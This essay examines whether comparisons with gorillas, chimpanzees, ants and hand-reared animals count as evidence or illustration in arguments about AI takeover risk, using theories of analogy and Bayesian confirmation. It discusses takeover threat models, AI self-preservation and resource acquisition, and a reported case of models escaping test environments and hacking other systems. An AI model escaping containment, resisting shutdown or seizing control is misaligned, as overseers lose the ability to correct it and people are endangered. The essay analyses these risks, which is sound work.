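# Comparisons with Gorillas, Chimpanzees and Ants in Arguments about AI Risk: Evidence or Illustration?

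## What the comparisons claim and the three jobs they can do

People who warn about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often explain the danger by saying that advanced AI would be to humans what humans now are to gorillas, chimpanzees or ants. In this report, "species comparison" means a remark of this kind. The AI in question is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has yet seen such a system deal with people, so a familiar case of unequal intelligence is a natural substitute for direct evidence.

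The idea that machines could stand to people as people stand to animals predates the computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), opponents of machinery fear that people will come to rank "no higher in comparison with them, than the beasts of the field with ourselves". In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) traces this history and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected "unhuman superminds" whose affairs would be to human concerns as human affairs are to those of bacteria. Russell counts Moravec among those resigned to letting machines inherit the future, so likening people to a lower form of life is not necessarily a warning.

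### Gorillas and chimpanzees: who holds the power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the gorilla comparison. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he attributed humanity's position on Earth to capabilities of the human brain that other brains lack. He wrote that "the fate of the gorillas now depends more on" humans than on gorillas, and that if machine brains surpassed human ones, human fate would similarly depend on "the actions of the machine superintelligence".

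This is a claim about dominance, meaning one group's power to decide another's fate when their interests conflict. Dominance does not imply harm. Bostrom's sentence applies both to a gorilla in a well-guarded national park and to one in a poacher's snare, because both depend on human decisions. The choice of gorillas matters little, since the Oxford Martin School (2014) made the same point about "many animal species" when it announced the book. *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, made a stronger claim when it contrasted two primates, "one species dominating the planet and the other at the edge of annihilation". That wording links dominance to near-extinction, but a reader can accept that humans dominate gorillas and still doubt that dominance usually leads to near-extinction.

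In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) used chimpanzees for the same purpose. He said that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, yet the fate of Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 word symbols, depends far more on what humans do than on what apes do. (Kanzi was strictly a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee.) Bostrom argued that small changes in a brain can have such large effects. Only 250,000 generations separate Kanzi and the physicist Ed Witten from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. The differences between their brains must therefore be fairly minor, yet they account for the advance from broken-off branches to ballistic missiles.

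Later in the talk, Bostrom used the chimpanzees to answer the objection that people could switch off an AI that misbehaved. He asked why the chimpanzees had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", and replied that humans are intelligent adversaries who see threats coming, as a superintelligence would too. He treated what such an AI would want as a separate and trickier question.

Russell gave the comparison its best-known name, the "gorilla problem". Around ten million years ago, he wrote, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". In Russell's version, unlike Bostrom's, the losing side created its rival. The problem is whether humans can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines, and the comparison leaves that question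 open. Russell grants that if unease about smarter machines were the only consideration, the only plausible response would be to curtail AI research. He then looks for the mechanism of harm outside the comparison, in the difficulty of giving a machine the right objective.

Others have turned the remark into an argument with explicit premises. In AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues set it out roughly as follows: humans control the world because of their superior cognitive abilities; if another "species" surpassed them, humans would lose control and the future would lose most of its value; AI will be that species. The comparison with gorillas bears directly on the loss of control, but the loss of value needs a further premise about what AI would do with control.

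### Ants: harm without malice

The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to make a point about motive. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in October 2015, reproduced in Tegmark's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (2015), a teacher asked him how to deal with the popular belief in "evil AI". Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, he said, but if "there's an anthill in the region to be flooded, too bad for the ants". He repeated the passage in his last book, and the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes it from there.

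The comparison takes the AI's power for granted. It works well against the belief that only a hostile machine could be dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI would have anything like a dam to build. A biologist made nearly the same point in the same session, saying that living species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have optimised them to reproduce, and that AI has no such history. Hawking agreed that people should not assume AI will have the goals of evolved creatures. His case rests mainly on a different argument, which doesn't involve ants and which he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Whatever goal a very intelligent AI has, surviving and acquiring more resources will help it reach that goal.

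### Hand-reared animals: a temperament that training hides

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, offered a very different comparison in a 2023 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. She compared building AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, an idea she credited to a podcast about art. The animal may be charming and its keeper may raise it carefully, but "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". She recalled stories in which a chimpanzee lived in a human home for years, went for walks in the neighbourhood and visited grocery stores, until one day something frightened it and it killed the person who had been like a parent to it.

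Cotra worries about an AI's motives. She said that a chimpanzee or a lion cub probably understands physical objects much as people do, and that an AI trained on human language will probably share human concepts even more fully. But the keeper fails to see the animal's impulses. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, made a similar comparison in a CBS News interview in April 2025, likening humanity to the owner of a "really cute tiger cub". He introduced it as the best way to understand the situation "emotionally", which is a modest claim for the comparison.

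In the gorilla comparison, humans stand for the AI and the ape stands for humanity, whereas in Cotra's, the ape stands for the AI and humans stand for themselves. Cotra's comparison also doesn't rely on superior intelligence, since a grown tiger is stronger than the owner who misjudged it but no cleverer.

### From chimpanzee to Einstein: how large the gap could be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to argue that AI could destroy humanity, uses the chimpanzee to mark a point on a scale of intelligence. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky (2008) remarked that in everyday life this scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He drew a longer one, with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end and the line continuing far to the right. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, with perhaps some minor genetic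 differences, while both differ vastly more in design from a chimpanzee.

The scale has implications for the speed of AI progress. In the blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander (2017) wrote that people treat the step from mouse to chimpanzee as about equal to the step from an ordinary person to Einstein, and forecast AI progress accordingly. He called the first gap immense and the second trivial, whether measured by number of neurons or by the evolutionary work involved. In Bostrom's talk, AI takes many years of work to reach the level of a chimpanzee and then the village idiot, but passes Witten "a few moments later".

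This comparison is the most contestable, and its consequences are the easiest to check against the actual pace of AI. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky conceded that he had filled the far right of the scale with planet-sized brains from science fiction, and so had generalised from fictional evidence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) criticises the linear picture of intelligence, on which a narrow AI system ranks below humans even though it outperforms them at particular tasks. Russell also doubts that a linear scale of intelligence will ever be strictly accurate.

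These claims are independent of one another. Even if Hofstadter is right about Einstein, humans might end up dependent on machines only somewhat cleverer than themselves, and the gorilla comparison would still hold. The gap could also turn out to be enormous and the AI still have a gentle temperament, in which case Cotra's chimpanzee would be a poor comparison.

| Comparison | In the part of AI | In the part of humanity | What would count against it |
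|---|---|---|---|
| Gorillas (Bostrom, Russell) | Humans | Gorillas | Humans owe their dominance to something AI would lack |
| Ants (Hawking's answers) | The dam builder | Ants | AI gives human welfare real weight in its plans |
| Hand-reared animals (Cotra's interview, Hinton's interview) | The chimpanzee or tiger | The keeper | Training shapes an AI's motives as well as its manners |
| The scale (Yudkowsky, Bostrom's talk) | A point moving along a line | Two marks close together | Human abilities span a wide range, or no single line exists |

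### Some terms

An analogy takes a conclusion about a familiar case, the source, and applies it to an unknown case, the target. In the gorilla comparison, the source is the relation between humans and gorillas, and the target is the relation between advanced AI and humans. Source and target always differ in many ways, but most of the differences, such as the gorilla's fur, don't affect the conclusion. A disanalogy is a difference that does. For example, companies train and test their AI systems, but gorillas never trained or tested the first humans. Cotra used the word in this sense when her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people who aren't worried think of AI as a tool like Google Maps. She said the disanalogy is that programmers wrote Google Maps by hand, while today's AI comes out of "a black box search procedure".

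An intuition pump, a term invented by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a scenario built to draw out an intuition, which may or may not be sound. In a chapter of *The Third Culture* that Brockman (1996) put online under the title "Intuition Pumps", Dennett recalled that he first used the term as an insult, against a thought experiment by his fellow philosopher John Searle. "They're not arguments, they're stories", he said, though he thought them fine in the right hands. By 2013 he had warmed to them, and *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* quotes him declaring that he loved them. Russell's question "How do the gorillas feel about this?" is a small intuition pump, because it gets the reader to take the losing side's perspective before any premise has been stated. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the species comparison as an intuition pump, though he calls it "very far from airtight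 logic" in a passage that AI Impacts reproduces.

### One sentence about gorillas, put to three uses

Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas. A speaker can use this one observation to illustrate an argument, to prove that something is possible, or to give evidence that something is probable. Each use requires more of the observation than the one before.

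If a speaker has already argued that power comes from capability, that companies are building systems more capable than people, and that nobody knows how to keep such systems obedient, the gorilla comparison helps the audience picture losing control. The argument doesn't depend on the comparison, so a listener who had never heard of gorillas could assess the premises just as well. At worst, the comparison misrepresents the argument.

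The gorilla comparison can also serve as a possibility proof, a real case which shows that something can happen but not how often. One case is enough to answer someone who insists that a physically weaker species could never gain power over a stronger one, even if the gorillas were unlucky. Hawking reasoned this way when a questioner suggested that no creature can surpass the intelligence of its creator. He pointed out that humans evolved to be smarter than their ape-like ancestors. Russell did something similar with the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. Russell answered that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet survive only because people allow it. So one species can dominate another without beating it on every dimension. But a possibility proof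 shows only that things like its own case can happen, so comparisons with apes don't settle whether software can come to dominate the company that wrote it.

A comparison needs more support when it is used as evidence of probability. The claim is then that humans will *probably* end up like gorillas, and the natural way to support it is with frequencies. A reference class is a set of cases similar enough to the unknown one to supply a frequency for it. Gorillas might belong to the class of animals that have had to share their habitat with humans. The base rate is how often an outcome occurs within the class, here the share of those animals whose fate came to depend on humans. Bostrom's sentence gives one member of the class and no base rate. It also doesn't specify the class, and the rate depends on which class is chosen. Russell lists, among remarks he thinks people should regret making,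 the argument that machines have never killed millions of people and so never will. That argument relies on a base rate of zero, taken from the class of machines so far. Russell replies, correctly, that there is a first time for everything, but this does not explain why the record of apes should count for more than the record of machines.

Speakers seldom say which use they intend, and audiences tend to assume the most ambitious one. Hawking used ants as an illustration and ended with a plea: "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants." The Independent (2015) reported his answer with the words "humans will be like ants" in its headline. Hinton's tiger cub comparison is easy to misread in the same way because he also gives odds. Fortune (2025) reported that he put the chance of AI displacing and wiping out humans at 10% to 20%, but that figure cannot be derived from anything about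 tiger cubs.

Writers take three views of the comparison. Some hold that it is evidence, because what happened between humans and other animals should change how likely people think it is that AI will take control. Others hold that it only illustrates an argument about capability and goals, which would be equally strong without it. The rest hold that it misleads, because it gives people a vivid but unjustified picture of AI, and that people should argue about AI directly instead.

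## How an analogy can support a conclusion

Anyone who offers the gorilla comparison as evidence is making an argument by analogy, which uses known resemblances between a source and a target to infer a further one. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to separate good arguments of this kind from bad ones. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy for life on other planets. These planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, several have moons and all turn on an axis, so he thought it "not unreasonable" that living creatures inhabit them.

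Like Reid's argument, many species comparisons rest on one known case and a list of resemblances that nobody has shown to matter. John Stuart Mill dismissed Reid's argument because people knew too little about the planets, but he thought resemblances could be counted. He reasoned that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is 0.9. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha explains why counting fails. Properties have no natural units, so the count depends on how one describes them. The list is also never a random sample, because an advocate picks out similarities and a critic picks out differences. A critic of the gorilla comparison could list many differences, such as AI's lack of a body or a childhood, without showing that any of them has to do with power.

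### Hesse: similarities across, causes down

Giving up on analogies may not be possible. Mary Hesse, in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory* (1964), argued that inductive arguments can apply to the real world only if they contain elementary analogical steps. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), she proposed a way to tell which resemblances matter.

Hesse drew an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The relations across a row, which she called horizontal, are similarities and differences. The relations down a column, which she called vertical, connect the properties of a single thing and are usually causal. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, which is about whether humans live on the moon. The Earth and the moon are both spherical, but only the Earth has an atmosphere. The Earth has humans, and the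 table has a question mark for the moon. Humans die without air, and a spherical shape does nothing to keep them alive, so the argument is bad, and adding more similarities like shape would not make it good.

The gorilla comparison fits the same layout, except that each column describes a relation between two groups.

| | Source: humans and gorillas | Target: AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Humans have much greater cognitive ability than gorillas | Superintelligent AI would have much greater cognitive ability than humans |
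| Difference | Gorillas had no say in what humans became | Humans design, train and test AI |
| Not yet known | Humans want land that gorillas live on | Would AI want things that humans have? |
| Conclusion to carry over | Humans control the gorillas' fate | Would AI control humanity's fate? |

Things can share a system of relations without being alike, as Gentner (2025) points out in *Analogy*, so it is no objection to this table that a data centre looks nothing like a person. The argument does require that humans' greater cognitive ability *caused* their control over gorillas, as in the left-hand column, and that the same kind of cause can operate in the right-hand column.

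Hesse set three requirements for an argument from analogy: some observable similarity, a causal relation in the source that nobody has compelling reason to deny in the target, and no known difference in anything essential. Bartha considers them too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He knew that points attracted the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and he had listed twelve resemblances between that fluid and lightning, but he knew of no causal link between the twelve and the attraction. Bartha says it was still a good argument because the correlation was strong. Franklin also used it only to call for a test, writing "Let the experiment be made." Somebody who argues from gorillas alone has one outcome and no correlation, so their argument needs the causal claim.

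A closer match doesn't always make a stronger argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but life is more likely on ancient Mars because cold makes it harder for life to survive. Similarly, some differences between AI and humans strengthen the gorilla comparison. Software can copy itself faster than humans can raise children, which would, if anything, make it easier for AI to gain control than it was for humans.

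### Bartha: state the connection, then look for a break

Bartha built on Hesse's scheme and set two requirements for an argument by analogy. The first is a "prior association", a clearly stated connection in the source between the shared features and the feature that the argument attributes to the target. The second is "potential for generalization", which requires that nobody has a compelling reason to deny that the same connection could extend to the target. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, turns these requirements into a test. The arguer lists the critical factors, which are the features of the source that are essential to the connection. At least one of them must have a known counterpart in the target, and the argument fails if any of them is known to lack one.

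Bartha's example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, of all boxes whose edges have a given total length, the cube should have the largest volume. To find the critical factors, Bartha looks at the proof for rectangles. If two adjacent sides add up to a constant *c* and one of them is *x*, the area is *x*(*c* − *x*), and calculus shows that this is greatest when *x* is half of *c*. The proof uses formulas for area and perimeter, a fixed perimeter and a theorem about maxima, all of which have counterparts in three dimensions. So the conjecture about cubes is plausible before anyone has proved it, even though a box has one more dimension than a rectangle.

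Cotra's hand-reared chimpanzee is a weaker analogy. The natural explanation of those stories is that a chimpanzee inherits impulses from wild ancestors and a kind upbringing doesn't remove them. Wild ancestry is then a critical factor, and AI has none, so the comparison fails as it stands. Cotra could make the more general claim that a process that rewards good behaviour can leave other motives untouched. AI training might well fit that description. But stories about chimpanzees support a claim about training in general much less strongly than a claim about chimpanzees, so the general version would be more relevant to AI but have less evidence behind it.

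An argument that passes Bartha's test has a conclusion that is "prima facie plausible", which he explains as a serious possibility that deserves investigation. This is stronger than showing that something is possible, since many implausible things are possible, but weaker than giving it a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that philosophers have found it difficult to translate between plausibility and probability. The test is also lenient, because unknown factors don't count against an argument, and a great many factors are unknown for a technology that nobody has yet seen. Bartha acknowledges the worry that his model is too permissive.

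### Norton: facts about the subject, not the form of the argument

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that no general test will ever separate good inductive inferences from bad ones. In the paper that introduced his view, he compared two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at a certain temperature, so all do, and some samples of wax melt at a certain temperature, so all do. Chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the first, drawn from only a few samples. The second is fragile because "wax" is a general name for various substances. A fact about chemical elements justifies the inference about bismuth, and no rule about the words "some" and "all" could distinguish it from the one about wax.

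This matters for an argument that starts from humans, the only example of its kind. If "a much more cognitively capable group" is like "bismuth", and such groups behave alike in the relevant way, a single example could be nearly enough to support the conclusion. The human example gives much less support if the phrase is more like "wax" and covers Stone Age hunters, chess programs and future AI systems that have little in common. Kevin Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions is strongest here, because it is a reason to suspect that the phrase is like "wax", although it doesn't show that humans are safe from AI.

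*The Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2021) treats analogies in the same way. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight. The points grew until they joined the sunlit part. Mountain peaks on Earth also catch the sun before the plains do, so Galileo inferred that the moon had mountains, and used geometry to estimate that the tallest was four miles high. Norton argues that the resemblance to the Earth gave this inference little support. Its justification was what he calls the "fact of analogy", that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows on both bodies. Galileo could instead have compared the moon to the face of a person turning toward a lantern, where the nose lights up first.

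If Norton is right, the gorillas may be replaceable. If some general fact connects capability with power in both apes and software, that fact justifies the conclusion about AI, and the gorillas just make it easier to see. Without such a fact, no amount of resemblance between the two cases is enough. Aristotle's "argument from example" is similar: one case supports a generalisation, and the generalisation yields the conclusion. As Bartha points out, once somebody has established the generalisation independently, the original case is irrelevant. The gorillas could still be part of the reason for believing the generalisation, and much of the disagreement over whether the comparison is evidence or illustration is about whether they are.

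Norton's approach also allows an analogy to hold for one conclusion and fail for another. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by something like surface tension. The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf suspected that the analogy was "only very superficial", but they judged it by deriving predictions and comparing them with experiment, not by weighing similarities against differences. The model was poor at predicting the energy levels of excited nuclei but good at predicting when a nucleus becomes unstable enough to split. Similarly, a comparison with gorillas might be right about who would hold power but wrong about what they would do with it.

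Bartha objects that people often discover the fact of analogy only at the end of an inquiry. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms might give off light at fixed frequencies much as a tuning fork gives off sound, and they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They were wrong, since the true explanation came from quantum theory, but Bartha thinks the idea deserved to be taken seriously at the time. In *Author's Responses*, Norton (2020) replies that an analogical inference is good only if the fact behind it is true, and that otherwise it is a fallacy, even if nobody can tell at the time. He adds that he is concerned with what justifies an inference, not how scientists find one, and he agrees that an account like Bartha's could be useful in practice.

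Researchers cannot yet use Norton's standard to judge the gorilla comparison, because nobody has established whether a general fact about capability and power covers machines, but the standard does show what they would have to find out. They can apply Bartha's standard today, though it yields only a weak verdict.

### The likelihood ratio

Neither standard produces a number, but anyone who says that humans will *probably* lose control to AI needs at least a rough one. As Maher explains in *Confirmation Theory*, many theorists hold that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence does so. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

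Let H be the hypothesis that a much more cognitively capable group normally gains power over a less capable one, and let E be the observation that humans control the gorillas' fate. Suppose someone initially gives H a probability of 20%, and thinks E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 0.375, so E raises the probability of H from 20% to about 27%.

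Counting gives the same result. Suppose H is true in 200 of 1,000 possible worlds and false in 800. Humans control the gorillas in 180 of the 200 and in 480 of the 800. H is therefore true in 180 of the 660 worlds with human control, or 27%. If the probability of E without H is 0.1 instead of 0.6, humans control the gorillas in only 80 of the 800 worlds. H is then true in 180 of the 260 worlds with human control, and belief in it rises to about 69%.

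| Probability of E if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in H, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 69% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them, but they show that the dispute is about how likely human control over gorillas would be if H were false. Most people can agree that such control is about what one would expect if H is true, and the exact probability makes little difference. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 in the original example moves the answer from 27% to 29%.

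Someone who thinks that humans owe their position to something other than cognitive ability, such as skilful hands, will assign a high probability to humans controlling gorillas even if H, the claim that ability normally brings power, is false. Someone who suspects that the speaker chose gorillas *because* humans dominate them will also put that probability high. Someone who finds the rival explanations unconvincing, and thinks human control would be a remarkable coincidence if H were false, will put it low.

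The 69% is only a degree of belief in H, which describes what "normally" happens, not AI specifically, and AI might be an exception. A forecast also requires estimates of how likely companies are to build AI far more capable than people, and how likely such AI is to follow the usual pattern.

### Evidence that everybody already had

Bostrom's readers already knew that humans control what happens to gorillas. This creates a technical difficulty for the calculation above, because on the Bayesian account of evidence it uses, people change their beliefs when they learn something new. Anyone who already knows E gives it a probability of 1, so taking it into account again changes nothing. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen warned that anyone who follows a rule that lets them raise their confidence without new evidence will accept as fair a series of bets that is certain to lose them money.

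One solution is that an analogy helps set the starting probability, when a person first assesses a hypothesis. Few people had put any probability on H before they heard about superintelligence. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies are among the most important ways of showing that a new hypothesis is serious, meaning that it deserves a high enough starting probability for later evidence to make it more probable than its rivals. On this view, the 20% in the worked example is the probability the person would give H without considering the gorillas, and 27% or 69% is the starting probability once they are included.

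If the 20% already reflected a lifetime of knowing that humans run the planet, adjusting it for the gorilla comparison would count the same evidence twice. Most adults' hunches about intelligence and power probably do draw on this knowledge to some extent, so it is hard to say how much hearing the comparison should change anyone's estimate, though hearing it a tenth time should certainly not change it further.

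Some Bayesians also allow people to revise a starting probability on reflection, without following any rule. Archaeologists do this when they reinterpret old finds, and the gorilla comparison might similarly help someone notice a connection between two things they already knew. Bartha calls this a "dark corner" of the theory, where rationality has no clear rules.

Research on the source avoids the difficulty because it produces new results. Some physicists argue that laboratory models of black holes ("dumb holes") can provide evidence about real ones because the same mathematics describes both. Critics reply that nobody knows whether that mathematics really describes black holes. Apes and AI don't share any such equations. But a discovery about why humans came to dominate other animals would still be ordinary new evidence about H, and could raise or lower belief in it.

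### Which cause carries over, and what would break it

To assess any species comparison, one needs to know which causal relation is supposed to carry over to AI, and it isn't always the gap in intelligence. In Hawking's remark about ants, harm follows because the builder has a project and doesn't care about what is in the way. People building dams have flooded the homes of other people who were just as intelligent, so this kind of harm doesn't require a gap in intelligence. Evidence that AI will be only slightly more intelligent than humans would therefore weaken the gorilla comparison much more than the ant comparison.

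The argument that humans are in charge of gorillas because humans are smarter leaves out the steps between intelligence and control. A fuller version might be that planning and language allowed humans to make better tools and act together in large numbers, that humans used these advantages to take land, and that gorillas could neither see this coming nor prevent it. A reader can then check each step against AI by asking whether it would have the means to act in the world, whether it would want anything that humans hold, and whether humans would fail to see the danger, or see it and be unable to respond.

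A difference between the two cases breaks the comparison if it removes one of these steps. AI's lack of hands matters only if human control depended on hands. People's role in making AI matters if gorillas lost control partly because they had no say in what humans became. One way to test someone's view of this second difference is to ask what would have happened if gorillas had bred early humans for obedience over thousands of generations. Anyone who thinks humans would have stayed obedient has found a critical difference, while anyone who thinks they would have taken over anyway needs to explain how, which the history of real gorillas doesn't show.

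## The view that the comparison is evidence

### Intelligence as the cause of human power

A comparison with gorillas can be evidence about AI only if whatever gave humans their power could also be present in AI. In a radio interview in January 2015, Scott Simon of the American public broadcaster NPR asked Bostrom how machines that people invent, program and can switch off could ever undo them. Bostrom replied that intelligence, not "stronger muscles or sharper claws", put the gorillas' fate in human hands, and that "similarly" machines that exceed human intelligence "could be very powerful relative to us" (*Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side*, transcript published by the Californian station KVPR, 2015).

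This goes further than the sentence in Bostrom's book, because it names a cause and rejects another, strength. He is surely right to reject strength, since chimpanzees are stronger than people and tigers have better claws. But humans also differ from apes in other ways, such as the knowledge each generation hands on to the next, and his argument against strength doesn't rule those out. Bostrom also had a reason unconnected with gorillas to think machines could get far enough ahead of humans. He saw nothing to suggest that the human brain is near the physical limits of information processing, and pointed out that a steam shovel already outperforms human muscle.

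The second species argument, as Katja Grace and colleagues reconstructed it for AI Impacts, also depends on Bostrom's causal claim. They print objections next to the argument and don't endorse it. Its first premise is that when humans and other animals want to use the same land differently, humans tend to get their way, and that they do so because they are more cognitively capable. Few people would dispute the first part. The second part is Bostrom's claim, and the next premise extends it from humans to any "species" that surpassed them. If humans prevail for some other reason, the inference fails.

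That second premise also moves from losing control to losing nearly everything of value. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, offered one way to connect the two in a 2017 blog post that AI Impacts quotes. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if they want the same thing and only one can have it, and he expected both to want to be the dominant species. He thought the best outcome was probably a merger of humans and machines. In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more careful claim, that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" *if* AIs don't want to obey. He also replaced general cognitive ability with ability at the tasks humans use to maintain control. This change addresses one of the listed objections, that a calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic but doesn't control anyone.

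Facts about apes can't support the last premise, that AI will be the more capable "species", because it is a claim about technology. In May 2026 Hinton told an audience in New York that companies are making new "beings" that will be much smarter than people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, also reports cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's reply that researchers are making "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. Marcus is mainly concerned with whether these systems experience or understand anything. The argument doesn't require that they do, because a system with no inner life could still outmanoeuvre people. But it does require AI to pursue aims of some kind, since otherwise AI couldn't be a party to the conflict.

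The evidence on that point comes from AI itself. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that some of their models had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel said these models were "just trying to complete their goals".

### Hinton's generalisation and its exception

Bostrom argues from one relationship, between humans and other animals, while Hinton makes a claim about how often less intelligent things control more intelligent ones, which is what an argument about probability needs. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, which the Nobel Prize organisation recorded in December 2024, he said that, "if you look around", on the whole they don't. The only good exception he knew was a baby controlling its mother, but he noted that the two don't differ much in intelligence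 and that evolution "had to put a lot of work into making that happen". He didn't treat the pattern as conclusive. He said that people have never been in this situation before, and that anyone who is sure AI will take over is as crazy as anyone who is sure all will be well.

In August 2025 Hinton based a proposal on this exception. He told a conference that mother and baby are "the only model we have" and urged companies to give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). To explain how such instincts work, he told the journalist Jany Hejuan Zhao that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for nurturing it, and that she genuinely cares (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). He said most mothers wouldn't switch these instincts off if they could,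 because they know the child would suffer. He expects that an AI with similar instincts would keep them even if it could rewrite its own code.

Hinton kept using both the rule and the exception in 2026. At a Toronto conference that spring, he called the maternal proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. In August he told CNN that he doesn't think people can keep control of such systems by "just outthinking them". At a science festival in Tenerife in October, he paused after remarking that people think they are cleverer than chickens and so don't consider chickens worthy of rights (Magdaleno, 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*).

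Hinton put the comparison most pointedly in a podcast interview with Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in the essay *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. He asked how many examples Kantrowitz knew of "where a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing", and Kantrowitz answered "Zero". In the Chinese transcript in *Hinton吹哨了：AI已经有意识* (听雨, 2026), Kantrowitz then brings up the baby himself. Hinton agrees, adds that cats and dogs are examples too, and describes a family cat named Tia who stares at people with big eyes until they give her cheese.

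Whether Tia controls her owners depends on what "control" means. She gets the cheese, but her owners decide whether she sees a vet, whether she has kittens and where she lives. The humans remain dominant over the cat, as the mother does over the baby. The baby and the cat get what they want because the stronger party wants to give it to them. On a strict reading of "control", Hinton's rule therefore has no exceptions. His proposal still stands, but as a proposal for living well without control.

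The rule also supports a weaker conclusion than the gorilla comparison is usually meant to show. If less intelligent beings don't control more intelligent ones, humans should doubt that they could control a superintelligence. It doesn't follow that the superintelligence would control humans, because there may be no control in either direction, as with elephants and moths. Someone who has other reasons to expect dangerous behaviour from AI may need only the weaker conclusion.

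The rule rests on fewer cases than it seems to. With Kantrowitz, Hinton added "much" to both halves of the question. That excludes the mother and baby, since he had said they are close in intelligence, and most other pairs in which one party might try to control the other. The remaining cases are largely pairs of humans and various animals, which is the comparison Bostrom makes. Hinton also doesn't seem to derive a probability directly from the rule. In Toronto he put the risk that AI leads to human extinction "optimistically" below 15%. Extinction is a narrower outcome than losing control, but the figure would still be surprising from someone who thought that a rule without exceptions settled the matter.

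Hinton's reasons from 2024 make it doubtful that the exception could be copied. Evolution had a very long time to produce maternal care, and he complains that companies put almost no resources into anything similar. 听雨 asks why an AI would treat humans as its babies, when a mother protects her *own* baby. Hinton expects, as Omohundro did, that a capable AI will work out that it must survive. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* argues that this conclusion would probably override care for humans if the two conflicted, because the care would be a preference that came from training. This isn't obvious, because Hinton derives self-preservation from whatever goals the AI has. If its main goal were human welfare, it would want to survive for the sake of humans.

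### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

The human case needs far less support when it is used to make a more modest claim. In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay against the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI could design better AIs in a runaway process. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

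Chollet argued that exceptional intelligence doesn't, on its own, give anyone "proportionally exceptional power", because people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that humans are too alike in design for the range among them to show how far intelligence could go. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. He said Chollet's reasoning would also let someone observe that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets and conclude that no human could walk on the Moon.

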